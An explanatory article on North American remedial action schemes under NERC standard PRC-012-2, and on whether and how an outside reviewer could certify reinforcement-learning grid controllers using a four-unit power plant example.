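# Remedial action scheme validation as a template for certifying learned grid controllers

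## What is a remedial action scheme, and what must it pass before it goes into service?

A remedial action scheme (RAS) is an automatic system that monitors a power grid for predetermined conditions and, when one occurs, acts to prevent a larger problem. It may disconnect generators ("trip" them), cut off some customers ("shed load") or switch lines in and out. An older name for it is a special protection system. In North America, the owner of a scheme may not put it into service until an outside body has reviewed and approved it. This rule covers schemes on the Bulk Electric System (BES), the high-voltage part of the grid subject to mandatory reliability standards.

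That review could serve as a model for certifying newer grid controllers whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation, but it developed around schemes whose logic an engineer had written down.

### Why grids use these schemes

Grid planners have to allow for contingencies, which are unexpected losses of elements such as lines or generators. When a line drops out, its power shifts at once onto the remaining lines, which may overload. Generators in different places may also fall out of step with one another. Ordinary protection equipment does not solve this, because it is designed to find a fault on one piece of equipment and disconnect that piece. Ajao (2020) points out in *Improving the Resilience and Stability of the Power Grid through the Deployment* that it can even aggravate a wide-area problem, because each overloaded line that trips pushes more power onto the rest.

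The *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) from WECC, the regional reliability body for the western grid, gives cost and speed as the main reasons these schemes have spread. A scheme usually costs less than alternatives such as a major line or a power plant, and its owner can get permits for it, design it and build it sooner. Construction has often lagged behind the growth in power transfers, which leaves operators with thinner margins.

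Automatic action also matters because some problems develop faster than people can respond. According to WECC's engineers, the time available to stop generators from losing step is usually under one second and can be as short as a few cycles of alternating current (a cycle lasts a sixtieth of a second in North America). A slow voltage collapse may allow several seconds, and an overheating line several minutes. An operator can often deal with the overheating line by hand, but Ajao notes that a scheme that acts faster lets the operator load the line more heavily beforehand. He cites staff at California's grid operator who reported higher allowable transfers after they applied such schemes.

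Remedial action schemes are common. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, counted 552 in North America, including 282 in the West. The total is not current, because the western figure dates from April 2016 and most of the others come from a 2013 report.

### How a scheme works

Suppose a power plant has four generating units that each produce either 200 MW or nothing. Two lines, A and B, each rated at 500 MW, connect the plant to the grid. With all four units running, the lines share 800 MW, which is within their ratings. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 800 MW, which is 60% over its rating. A remedial action scheme allows the plant to run all four units, whereas a cautious operator without one would run at most two in case a line failed.

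The scheme must first detect the state of each line and the number of running units. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes*, the standard that governs these schemes, comes with notes on the common ways to tell that a line is open. The most common way uses electrical contacts that move with the circuit breaker and show its position. A current close to zero also indicates an open line, even when the line has opened at the far end.

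Arming makes the scheme ready to act. A line outage that does no harm on a quiet night may overload the remaining line during heavy use, so designers specify the grid conditions in which the scheme should be armed. The plant's scheme arms when output exceeds 500 MW, when three or four units are running. Below that level, a single line can carry the plant's full output.

The trigger is the event or measured condition that makes an armed scheme act. Here it is the loss of one line.

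Once triggered, the scheme uses logic to choose an action. If three units are running, it trips one, and if four are running, it trips two. Either action leaves 400 MW on the surviving line. The logic can be built from a few wired relay contacts, though designers now mostly use programmable controllers or microprocessor relays. Whatever the hardware, WECC expects the designer to document the logic, including every input and output, as a written description, equations, flow charts, tables or diagrams.

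The scheme acts by opening the breakers of the chosen units. In the example plant, it can trip only units 1 and 2, which is enough because any three running units must include at least one of them. If both are running and only one needs to be tripped, the scheme trips unit 1.

A scheme can err by doing too much as well as too little. Tripping one unit out of four would leave 600 MW on a 500 MW line. Tripping two out of three would leave 200 MW and waste output the line could have carried. WECC's engineers therefore ask for studies that find the minimum action for each contingency and, where it matters, the maximum. Dropping generation also lowers the frequency of the whole interconnected grid. In the West, a scheme should not drop more than a set limit unless it also sheds a matching amount of load, because a larger loss could trigger the separate relays that disconnect customers when frequency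 falls.

In a real scheme, these parts are often at different sites, connected by telecommunications channels. NERC's drafters advise that a lost or noisy channel should never cause a false trip.

### Twenty cases

The plant's logic is small enough to write out in full. Lines A and B can each be in service or out, and zero to four units can be running. That gives 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 cases, each with one correct response.

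| Lines in service | 0 units (0 MW) | 1 unit (200 MW) | 2 units (400 MW) | 3 units (600 MW) | 4 units (800 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | no action | no action | no action | no action | no action |
| A only | no action | no action | no action | trip one | trip two |
| B only | no action | no action | no action | trip one | trip two |
| neither | no action | no action | no action | no action | no action |

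Only four of the twenty cases call for a trip. In the bottom row, both lines are out, so the plant has no path to the grid and no line can overload. This design therefore lets the plant's own protection shut down the units. The unit counts in that row are those at the instant the lines were lost. Another designer might have the scheme trip units there too. Either choice is acceptable, provided that someone makes it, writes it down and defends it to a reviewer.

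The table works because the right response depends only on the present state of the lines and units. In some schemes, the response also depends on the order of events. Ajao describes one in which the loss of line 1 starts one action and the later loss of line 2 starts another, while the loss of line 2 alone starts nothing. A complete table for that scheme would be longer, because it would need separate entries for "line 1 went first" and "line 2 went first", but a person could still write it.

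### Events and conditions

The plant's scheme is event-based because a specific contingency, the loss of line A or line B, triggers it. A condition-based scheme responds to the state of the grid, whether or not a listed contingency came first. At the same plant, such a scheme could measure the power on each line and trip a unit whenever the flow stayed above 500 MW.

The flow-measuring version would catch overloads that nobody had listed, such as one caused by an operator starting a third unit while line B is out for repair. But it would have to wait for the overload to appear, whereas the event-based version can act as soon as the breaker opens. The delay hardly matters for an overheating line, but it may make the scheme too slow to keep generators from losing step.

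WECC's guide draws a finer distinction between schemes that detect an outage directly and parameter-based schemes, which infer the outage from a sudden change in a measured quantity such as power or voltage angle. Both are open-loop, meaning they carry out a planned action without checking its effect. Response-based schemes are closed-loop, meaning they monitor the grid's behavior during a disturbance and can add action step by step. They can match the action to the size of the disturbance more closely but are usually too slow to prevent instability after a severe one. Many real schemes combine events and measurements. The plant's scheme does so in a small way, since a measured output arms it and an event triggers it.

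### Two ways to be wrong

If line A fails while all four units are running and the scheme does nothing, line B has to carry 800 MW. This is called a failure to operate. If the scheme trips units 1 and 2 while both lines are healthy, the grid loses 400 MW for no reason. This is called an inadvertent operation.

Engineers have a word for the absence of each error. Dependability is the certainty that a scheme acts when it should, and security is the certainty that it does not act when it should not. (Security in this sense has nothing to do with hackers, although a forged measurement could of course cause either error.)

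Dependability and security can conflict. If the plant has two detectors on each line and either can start a trip, the scheme is less likely to miss an outage but more likely to trip by mistake. If both detectors must agree, it is less likely to trip by mistake but more likely to miss an outage. A two-out-of-three vote among three detectors does better on both counts but needs more equipment. NERC mentions voting as an acceptable way to improve security. For dependability, in its notes it suggests duplicate parts, automatic backups, or "over-tripping", in which the scheme drops more than it needs to so that it still drops enough if one part fails.

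### How one standard replaced the regional procedures

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The standard for remedial action schemes is PRC-012-2.

Before PRC-012-2, each region had its own way of reviewing schemes, and nobody could enforce the procedures under federal law. NERC had proposed three standards that told regional organisations to set up reviews, databases and periodic assessments, but it had not submitted the regional procedures. In 2007 FERC called these "fill-in-the-blank" standards and declined to act on them until it received those procedures. FERC recounts this in Order No. 837, published in the Federal Register as *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). In the meantime, owners were required to keep evidence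 of review and report schemes that misoperated, but no enforceable standard specified what the review should contain.

According to Henneberg and Erwin, FERC also objected that the drafts gave the work to the regional bodies. Those bodies' main task was to audit companies against NERC's standards, so this looked like a conflict of interest. A 2013 report for NERC then found that every region used its own review process and that several used their own definition of a scheme.

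NERC's board adopted PRC-012-2 in May 2016, FERC approved it in September 2017, and it took effect in the United States on 1 January 2021. It still appears to be in force. Texas RE (2025), the compliance body for the Texas grid, listed 1 January 2026 as the date for the first five-yearly evaluations under it. NSUARB's *NERC Mandatory Standards Subject to Enforcement in NS*, a list from Nova Scotia's utility regulator that is recent enough to include another standard's version for 2026, still includes PRC-012-2.

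### The life cycle under PRC-012-2

The standard's nine requirements, R1 to R9, assign duties to the RAS-entity, which is any company that owns all or part of a scheme, and to two kinds of outside organization. The Reliability Coordinator oversees the operation of a wide region, and the Planning Coordinator studies the future grid.

- Submission (R1): before a new or functionally modified scheme goes into service, or an old one retires, the RAS-entity sends the Reliability Coordinator a set package of information about it.
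- Review (R2): the Reliability Coordinator checks the scheme against a common checklist and replies in writing within four full calendar months, or on a schedule that both sides agree.
- Approval (R3): the RAS-entity resolves every reliability issue that the review found, to the Reliability Coordinator's satisfaction, before the scheme enters service.
- Evaluation (R4): at least once every five full calendar years the Planning Coordinator studies whether the scheme still does its job on the grid as it now is.
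- Analysis of operations (R5): within 120 days of any operation, or of any failure to operate when expected, the RAS-entity helps to establish whether the scheme acted for the right reason, as designed and with the right effect.
- Corrective plan (R6 and R7): when an evaluation, an analysis or a test exposes a deficiency, the RAS-entity submits a plan to fix it within six months and then carries the plan out.
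- Functional test (R8): the RAS-entity tests the working scheme at least every six years, or every twelve if the scheme has the "limited impact" designation for schemes whose errors cannot endanger the wider grid.
- Database (R9): the Reliability Coordinator updates its record of all the schemes in its area at least once a year.

In the first of these stages, a functional modification is a change to the conditions the scheme monitors, its actions, its logic, its hardware or its redundancy. Replacing a part like-for-like or correcting an error in the logic does not count.

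A finished design must be submitted, reviewed and approved before the scheme goes into service. Under NERC's rules, a coordinator who finishes a review a few weeks late commits a violation whose severity level depends on the length of the delay. If an owner skips the submission, or starts the scheme with an issue unresolved, the violation is always "severe".

NERC chose the Reliability Coordinator as reviewer because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely than the other parties to have a stake in the scheme. The coordinator may ask for information beyond the checklist and call in specialists, but it makes the final decision. In its notes, NERC favours a panel with experience in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment.

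For the four-unit plant, the owner's package would contain drawings of the site and the two lines, the 500 MW arming level, the detection settings, the logic and the studies behind them. Henneberg and Erwin list four basic studies. The first must show that the scheme's actions work, which here means that after either line fails, 400 MW remains on a 500 MW line. The second covers a false trip caused by a single faulty part, which could remove up to 400 MW from the grid without warning. The third covers the failure of a single part just when the scheme should act. The fourth covers other schemes and protection nearby, which might respond badly to the sudden loss of two units. A scheme with the limited impact designation is exempt from the two single-part requirements.

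The reviewer's checklist covers timing, arming, interactions and the effects of incorrect operation. Under another item, the reviewer verifies that the logic "appropriately correlates desired actions (outputs) with events and conditions (inputs)". For this plant, the reviewer can do that at a desk by checking the table's twenty cells one at a time.

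## What is a learned grid controller, and do current rules cover one?

A learned controller chooses actions from measurements using a mapping that comes from training instead of being written by an engineer. It is usually a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Whether its owner must submit it for review under PRC-012-2 depends on NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme. The answer is fairly clear for some uses of a trained model, but for the most ambitious use it depends on how one reads the word "predetermined".

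### Training in a simulator

The usual way to train a controller is reinforcement learning. The software, called an agent, tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for each and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the method with four main terms. The state is a list of numbers describing the grid at one moment. The action is what the agent does in that state, and the reward is the score that follows. The policy, which training produces, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

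Suppose the owner of the four-unit plant replaces the twenty-case table with a trained network. Every second the network reads 200 measurements, such as the flows on lines A and B, the breaker positions, the output of each unit and the voltages at nearby substations. It may trip any unit or ramp it (gradually raise or lower its output), so the units no longer have to run at either 200 MW or nothing. With four options for each unit (leave alone, raise, lower, trip), there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible actions every second. Even if each measurement could only be "high" or "low", there would be 2²⁰⁰ possible states, or more than 10⁶⁰.

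The designer of this controller does not write down what to do when line A fails. The designer writes a reward. A simple one might give one point per second for every 100 MW delivered and take away 20 points for every second in which a line carries more than 500 MW. The agent's goal is then the largest expected total of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

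Here r₀ is the reward in the first second, r₁ is the reward in the next, and so on. E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a steady reward of r points per second adds up to about 10r in the long run.

With line A out and all four units running, doing nothing earns 8 − 20 = −12 points a second, or −120 in total. Tripping two units earns 4 points a second, or 40 in total. Training therefore favours tripping two, which is also what the table says. But if the designer had set the penalty at 2 points instead of 20, doing nothing would earn 6 points a second and 60 in total. Training would then favour leaving line B at 60% over its rating. (The sums assume that the overloaded line stays in service. A simulator that modelled the line's failure would add a further cost.)

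The agent does not know these totals at the start. One common method begins with a guess for each state and corrects it after every step:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × estimate for next state − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets the size of each correction. For example, if the estimate for the state in which two units run safely on line B starts at 0 and α = 0.5, the first correction raises it to 2 and the second raises it to 3.9. After many more corrections, it settles near 40.

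A table of estimates works for a handful of states. For a state made up of 200 measurements, designers replace the table with a neural network, which is called deep reinforcement learning. The network gives an approximate value, or a set of action probabilities, for any state, including states that did not occur in training.

Much of the published work on the transmission grid concerns a different task from the plant's. In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE launched a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, for which it provides an open-source simulator, Grid2Op. Most contest agents relieve crowded lines by changing the grid's layout. They switch a line in or out, or split a substation so that the equipment connected to it forms two separate nodes. Van der Sar and colleagues write that such changes are appealing because they cost almost nothing, whereas paying generators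 to change their output is expensive. They add that there are too many possible layouts for conventional optimisation to search.

Grid2Op's scenarios advance in five-minute steps. An agent trained at that pace could learn to deal with a slowly overheating line, but not to keep generators synchronized, because they can lose synchronism in under a second.

### Arming, triggering and choosing actions

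A trained model could run only part of a scheme, such as the arming. The plant's written scheme arms above a fixed 500 MW. A line can carry more on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one, so a model could predict the safe flow from the weather and adjust the arming level to match.

The rest of the scheme would stay the same, which limits the harm that some errors can do. If the model set the level too low, at 350 MW, the scheme would be armed with two units running, but the table would still specify no action if a line failed. Setting it too high, at 650 MW, would be worse because the scheme would be unarmed with three units running, and the loss of one line would put 600 MW on the other.

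A model could also do the triggering by working out from the measurements whether line A had opened. The written table would then select the response. *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE (Dziho, 2026), gives a small example of the errors to expect from this kind of model. Dziho trained one to label points on a 180-point test network as normal or at risk of voltage trouble. In his results, the model missed five of the 21 at-risk points and raised false alarms at two of the 24 normal ones.

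If the model were used as a trigger, its five misses would be failures to operate and its two false alarms would be inadvertent operations. Dziho meant the model as a teaching example and used a single static snapshot of the network with no contingencies, so his figures don't show how well a purpose-built trigger could perform.

The third use is choosing the actions, as in the learned version of the plant. Here the network does more than replace the table, because "leave all four units alone" is one of the 256 options. Its output each second determines both whether to act and what to do, so there is no separate arming level or trigger to inspect. Designers can add one back with a guard, which is fixed logic outside the network that can block or replace its actions.

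### Who acts, and whether the network keeps learning

In advisory use, a person decides whether to carry out the model's proposed action, while in closed-loop use the controller acts by itself. (WECC's guide uses "closed-loop" differently, for a scheme that checks the effect of its own actions.) Nobody can review a new proposal every second, so the learned plant controller makes sense only in closed loop. An advisory version would have to slow to the operator's pace, perhaps one proposal every few minutes, and could handle only slow problems.

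A second choice is whether to freeze the network. A frozen network keeps the weights it had at the end of training, so the same 200 measurements always give the same action probabilities. They also give the same action if the owner has the network always take the most probable one. If the network keeps learning in service, its weights change, and identical measurements might lead it to trip unit 1 today and unit 3 next month. Many training methods also explore, meaning they sometimes try an action to find out what it does. An unnecessary trip does no harm in a simulator, but at the plant it would take up to 200 MW off the grid.

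But a frozen network can go out of date. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by ERCOT, the grid operator for about 90% of the load in Texas, warns that power system models need continuous tuning because the grid changes, sometimes very fast. To keep up, an owner can retrain a copy offline and install it as a new frozen version.

### Does a trained network "detect predetermined System conditions"?

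FERC approved the present definition of a remedial action scheme in Order No. 818 (2015). In June 2016 it approved giving the older term, special protection system, the same definition from 1 April 2017, according to the order in the Federal Register. The definition covers a scheme "designed to detect predetermined System conditions" and "automatically take corrective actions", which may include, but are not limited to, adjusting or tripping generation, tripping load or reconfiguring the system. The scheme serves objectives such as keeping the bulk electric system stable, keeping voltages and flows acceptable, or limiting a cascade. The definition also lists fourteen exclusions.

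Most of this definition easily fits the learned plant controller, which in closed loop automatically trips or adjusts generation to keep line flows acceptable. Its use of a neural network does not exclude it. NERC's *"Remedial Action Scheme" Definition Development* (2014), the drafting team's explanation of the wording, makes clear that the test does not depend on the hardware or platform. It gives the example of the energy management system, the software operators use to monitor and run a grid. In normal use that software is not a remedial action scheme. If someone configures it to detect and correct predetermined conditions, those automatic functions become part of one, but the rest of the software does not.

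If a learned model set the arming level, the plant's scheme would still be a remedial action scheme, with the model as part of its logic. Adding the model to an existing scheme would change that logic, which is a functional modification and needs a new review. A scheme with a learned trigger would also qualify, because the loss of line A is a predetermined condition whether a breaker contact or a neural network detects it.

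The definition is harder to apply when the network chooses the actions. On a narrow reading, "predetermined" means that someone identified the conditions in advance. The trained network has no list of such conditions, and it produces an output for every state, foreseen or not. The history of the wording gives this reading some support, because the older definition covered schemes that detect "abnormal or predetermined" conditions and the drafters of the new one left out "abnormal". A controller that responds to abnormal conditions in general would have fitted the older definition more easily.

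The drafters' notes on two of the exclusions support the same reading. One exclusion covers controllers that switch certain voltage equipment remotely. NERC explains that these do not respond to predetermined conditions but are for "general application to all System conditions", such as improving voltages or reducing losses. A neural network that runs every second in every system state looks rather like these controllers. The other exclusion covers devices that directly measure sub-synchronous resonance, a harmful electrical oscillation. A scheme still counts as a remedial action scheme if people built it to act on particular grid layouts and loadings after studies showed that these may put a generator at risk.

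On a broad reading, the conditions are predetermined if the designer chose in advance the problem that the controller must detect and correct. At the plant, that problem is a flow above 500 MW on either line. The designer wrote this limit into the reward, and it is as definite as the limit in an ordinary condition-based scheme. If the network is frozen after training, the conditions are also predetermined in the sense that the set of measurements that will lead to a trip is fixed, even though nobody has written it out and nobody could. This second argument fails if the network keeps learning, because the set can then change after the controller enters service.

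The broad reading suits the plant better. The drafters wanted a definition wide enough to cover the varied conditions and actions of real schemes, and they refused to make it depend on the platform. It would be odd if an owner could avoid the review by replacing a readable table with an unreadable neural network that trips the same units to prevent the same overload.

The narrow reading is more convincing for an agent that adjusts the whole grid's layout all day to reduce congestion, without targeting a particular hazard. Such an agent may be outside the definition even though no exclusion mentions it. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2014), the drafters' reply to industry, explains that a scheme missing from the exclusion list is a remedial action scheme only if it meets the whole definition.

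### The fourteen exclusions

Eight of the exclusions cover protective and similar local functions:

- protection that finds and isolates faults;
- underfrequency load shedding, and undervoltage load shedding by separate local relays;
- relays that respond when generators lose step or power swings across the grid;
- automatic reclosing of a line;
- protection of a single piece of equipment from damage, for example by overload;
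- disconnecting a line that is open at one end;
- protection of an area that has become cut off from the grid;
- direct detection of sub-synchronous resonance.

None of these describes the learned plant controller, but some have limits that matter for other learned schemes. For instance, undervoltage load shedding from a central controller is a remedial action scheme, so a trained network that shed load across a region in response to low voltage would probably need the review.

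Five more exclusions cover controls that regulate equipment: local control of devices such as transformers and capacitors, remote switching to support a single electronic voltage controller, remote switching of capacitors and reactors that an operator would otherwise do by hand, damping of oscillations, and generator controls. Under these exclusions, a learned controller could act in closed loop on the transmission grid without being a remedial action scheme. For example, a neural network that learned when to switch capacitors at distant substations, purely to regulate voltage, would fit the third exclusion. That exclusion depends on what the controller does, whether it is a trained network or a fixed rule.

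The plant's owner would have a weak case for using the exclusion for generator controls, even though ramping a unit is ordinary generator control. NERC describes the excluded items as traditional generator and turbine controls, such as speed governors and voltage regulators, while the definition includes "adjusting or tripping generation" as a corrective action. The listed items are also excluded only "individually". Automatic reclosing, for example, is excluded by itself but becomes part of a remedial action scheme when a larger scheme also cuts generation to prevent an overload. Ramping combined with tripping to protect line B looks much the same.

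The last exclusion covers automatic sequences that run only when an operator starts them. The drafters excluded these because the operator makes the decision and can carry out the steps by hand if the sequence fails. The exclusion fits advisory use well, such as when an operator reads the model's proposal, agrees and presses a button that trips two units. It does not cover switching on a closed-loop controller for the afternoon. The drafters distinguish starting a sequence from arming a scheme, because an armed scheme must still detect the critical conditions before it acts.

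| Closed-loop use | What the model determines | What remains written | Is it covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming | The level above which the scheme is ready | The trigger and the table of responses | Yes, as part of the scheme |
| Triggering | Whether a named condition has occurred | The list of conditions and the table of responses | Yes |
| Choosing actions for a stated hazard | When to act and what to do | The reward and the available actions | Probably, on the broad reading |
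| General adjustment of the grid | When to act and what to do | The reward and the available actions | Unclear, and some voltage controls are excluded |

### What official bodies have said

In a November 2024 white paper, NERC gave the human operator the final input on actions that an AI system generates, which amounts to advisory use. The white paper is guidance and does not change the definition or forbid closed-loop control. *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024), from ISON, a network of system operators, similarly describes research on AI as automated decision support for operations and planning.

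NERC's regional bodies have also treated AI mainly as an aid to people. Dziho told Texas RE's members in March 2026 that AI is a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators. In his diagram of a model in real-time use, an operator reviews each result before anyone makes a decision. Texas RE's regional assessment lists AI as a "moderate risk element", partly because of bad data and algorithmic errors. Dziho advises fitting AI into NERC's existing standards, including those on cybersecurity. That is sensible for a forecasting tool, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether the existing standard for remedial action schemes applies to a controller that chooses its own actions.

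ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), from another regional body, reports that NERC has issued an alert with seven essential actions on computational loads. The alert concerns large computing sites as customers, whose demand can drop or oscillate within seconds. In July 2026, Texas RE's *From the Desk of the CEO* (2026) pointed members to federal guidance on AI-related cybersecurity risks. Neither notice addresses the use of AI to control the grid.

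The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act's preamble describes these components as ones that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned controller that prevents line overloads seems to fit, and the test doesn't use the word "predetermined". The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and postponed them. The new date for uses that the Act lists by purpose, including this one, is 2 December 2027. The Act also has a rule on systems that change substantially after assessment.

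### What is running on real grids

Forecasting is the best-documented use. ERCOT reported in August 2025 that it was using two learned forecasting tools. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible customers. Both forecast up to a week ahead and update every hour. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors behind unusual market prices.

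Reinforcement learning appears in the same review only as a possibility, for jobs such as frequency control, congestion management and restoring the grid after a blackout. ERCOT says adoption of AI has been slow partly because what the models do is hard to interpret and explain.

Dziho lists similar real uses, including drone inspection of lines, load forecasting, vegetation monitoring and dynamic line rating, which estimates how much power a line can carry under current conditions. Dynamic line rating comes closest to a remedial action scheme, because a scheme's arming level often depends on a line's rating. But it produces a number for someone else to use and does not trip anything.

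None of these is a learned controller acting in closed loop on a transmission grid, and no such case is confirmed for 2025 or 2026. The Texas documents cannot rule one out elsewhere, because they do not cover the Dutch and German operator TenneT or State Grid of China, either of which might have gone further. RTE has sponsored research on trained agents through its contests since 2019, but the contests do not establish whether it lets one operate the French grid.

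## Can an outside reviewer approve a controller whose logic cannot be read?

If the owner of the four-unit plant submitted its learned controller for review, the Reliability Coordinator would have no known precedent to follow. It could still assess most items on the PRC-012-2 checklist much as it does now, because they concern what a scheme does to the grid. Three items concern the logic itself, and for those it would need a substitute for the table or diagram that an engineer normally supplies.

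### What the owner submits

Under R1, the owner fills in a checklist, Attachment 1. In the general part, the owner provides maps and drawings, a description of what the scheme does, and entries for the coordinator's database. In the planning part, the owner lists the contingencies and conditions the scheme must remedy, the actions it takes, and the studies showing that those actions work. The owner must also give the date of the studies and the grid conditions they assumed, and mention any future grid plans that will affect the scheme. The implementation part covers the equipment, the detection logic and its settings, the arrangements for a failed component, and the test procedure.

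The learned controller's owner could complete nearly all of this in the usual way, but the entry for logic and settings is different. Suppose the plant's network has two inner layers of 256 neurons, and each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. With 200 input measurements and 256 possible actions, the network contains about 183,000 adjustable numbers. The owner could submit all of them, and the reviewer would then literally have the complete logic and settings, but could not tell from reading them what the controller would do if line A failed.

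### Four months, then a decision

NERC describes the four months allowed for the review as consistent with current utility practice. The owner must then resolve any reliability issues the review identifies. NERC's examples are a lack of dependability, security or coordination with other equipment. The owner may propose a different fix from the reviewer's, but the coordinator decides whether it is good enough. If the scheme crosses a boundary between coordinators, each of them must approve it.

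R3 has no deadline. NERC reasons that the owner wants to start the scheme soon and that the coordinator knows the risks to the grid without it.

These rules already give a reviewer a good deal of power over a learned controller. The coordinator is not limited to the checklist, so it could demand training records without any change to the standard. If nobody can show when the controller will trip, the coordinator could also treat that as a security issue, which the owner would have to resolve.

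NERC chose the coordinator partly because it is independent. Independence matters more for a neural network than for a written scheme, because a reviewer can check an owner's table, while much of the evidence about a network comes from tests that its developer designed and ran.

### Twelve items on the reviewer's checklist

The coordinator works through its own list, Attachment 2, which has twelve items for a new scheme.

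| What the reviewer checks | Mainly concerns | Can the learned plant controller meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions achieve their purpose | Grid | Yes, if the network runs inside the study |
| Timing is suitable | Grid | Yes, by measurement |
| Arming conditions are suitable | Logic | It has no separate arming level to inspect |
| No adverse interactions | Grid | Only joint simulation can show this |
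| Effects of incorrect operation are known | Grid | Yes, from the list of possible actions |
| Limited impact or not | Grid | Yes, from studies of those effects |
| One faulty part cannot cause a harmful false operation | Grid | Yes for the hardware |
| Effects of future grid changes are known | Grid | Partly, because its behaviour may change too |
| Logic matches actions to conditions | Logic | Not by reading |
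| One failed part does not defeat the scheme | Grid | Yes for the hardware |
| Design allows testing and maintenance | Equipment | Yes |
| Arming procedure is clear and reliable | Logic | Only if the owner adds an arming step |

The effects of incorrect operation are the easiest to establish. Whatever its weights, the controller can choose only among 256 actions. Its worst false trip removes all four units, or 800 MW, compared with 400 MW for the written scheme. The owner could reduce that loss to 400 MW by connecting the controller's trip output only to units 1 and 2, although the controller could still ramp the other two down.

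Even the grid items take more work for a learned controller than for a written scheme. A planner can look up the written scheme's action in the table and enter it into a simulation by hand, but a learned controller has to run inside the simulation because nobody knows in advance which action it will choose.

### Matching outputs to inputs

The hardest item is whether the logic matches the desired actions to events and conditions. Checking this requires someone to have stated the desired actions, which in the written scheme are the entries in the table's twenty cells.

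The learned controller has more than one acceptable response to the same event. If line A fails at 600 MW, it can trip one unit and leave 400 MW, or ramp the units down by 100 MW in total and leave 500 MW. The ramp saves more output but keeps line B overloaded for a while. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the line can stand it, so it makes more sense to specify the result than the action. The owner might write three requirements:

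- While both lines are in service and within their ratings, the controller trips nothing.
- After one line fails, the flow on the other is at or below 500 MW within five seconds.
- If the plant was producing 600 MW or more when the line failed, at least 400 MW remains afterwards.

A reviewer can read these requirements, argue about the five seconds and test the controller against them, but this doesn't show the reviewer the controller's logic. Unless someone can prove mathematically that the network will never break a requirement, it could meet all three in every test and still break one in an untested state. The desk check of the written table avoids this problem because it covers all twenty cases.

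Attachment 2 does not prescribe a verification method, so a coordinator could mark the item as satisfied based on requirements and tests. That mark would be a weaker finding than the same mark for a written scheme. The coordinator should record the difference, because engineers who later rely on the approval may assume that someone checked every case.

### Evidence in place of readable logic

Other industries organise this kind of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, note that safety cases are used in aerospace, rail, defence and nuclear power. The writer starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. The writer also states the assumptions, because the argument fails if they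 are false.

AMLAS, first published in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), is a method for assuring the safety of a trained component in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the 2025 paper's worked example, a car must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames. These safety requirements set a minimum test score, which the component must also reach in rain, fog and glare and with damaged or partly hidden signs. The equivalent for the plant would be to repeat each test with missing readings, late readings and unusual flows.

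Paterson and colleagues argue that established software assurance methods do not apply to trained components, because developers replace a detailed specification with data. But AMLAS still begins with requirements from ordinary hazard analysis of the whole system, and the grid studies in Attachment 1 of PRC-012-2 serve much the same purpose. More of the standard may therefore be reusable than that argument alone suggests.

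AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer. It would suit a model that sets the plant's arming level from the weather, since engineers could compare each predicted safe flow with a measured or calculated one. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because the agent produces much of its own training data by acting. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS for reinforcement learning, using a delivery vehicle as its example. The paper leaves two issues for future work, and both would arise at the plant. The reward affects which situations the agent explores, and developers need safety evidence from simulation before deploying the agent in the real world.

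An agent that learned to keep output low in storms, for instance, would seldom encounter an overload of line B in a storm and would get little practice at correcting one. A reviewer should therefore ask not only for the list of training scenarios but also for a count of how often the agent met each kind of situation, the simulator version, and the reward.

The reward is short enough to check by hand, so a reviewer could catch an overload penalty that is too small and reject the design before anyone runs a test. But a sound reward only shows what the developer was aiming for. To find out what the network learned, the reviewer needs a copy of the frozen network. An engineer can then hold 199 measurements constant, vary the last one and see where the action changes. The reviewer can also take a digital fingerprint of the file and later confirm that the owner installed the same version.

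Finally, the reviewer should run the network on a simulator that the developer did not use for training. Suppose the training simulator delivered every reading instantly, but at the plant the flow reading for line B arrives three seconds late. Line A fails at 800 MW and the controller correctly trips two units. For the next three seconds the reading still shows 800 MW, and a network that relies on it might trip the other two units. A second simulator that included the delay would probably expose this fault, which further tests on the training simulator would never reveal.

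### One claim about the plant

The plant's safety case could include the second requirement above as a claim: when one line fails while the plant is producing more than 500 MW, the controller brings the flow on the other line to 500 MW or less within five seconds. The claim would apply to one frozen version of the network, on this year's grid, with all 200 measurements present and up to date.

The owner would support it with the reward calculation and with training records that show many line failures at every level of output. The reviewer would then test the controller against 3,000 randomly chosen line failures on a separate simulator. If the controller passed every test, the reviewer could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, since a controller with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

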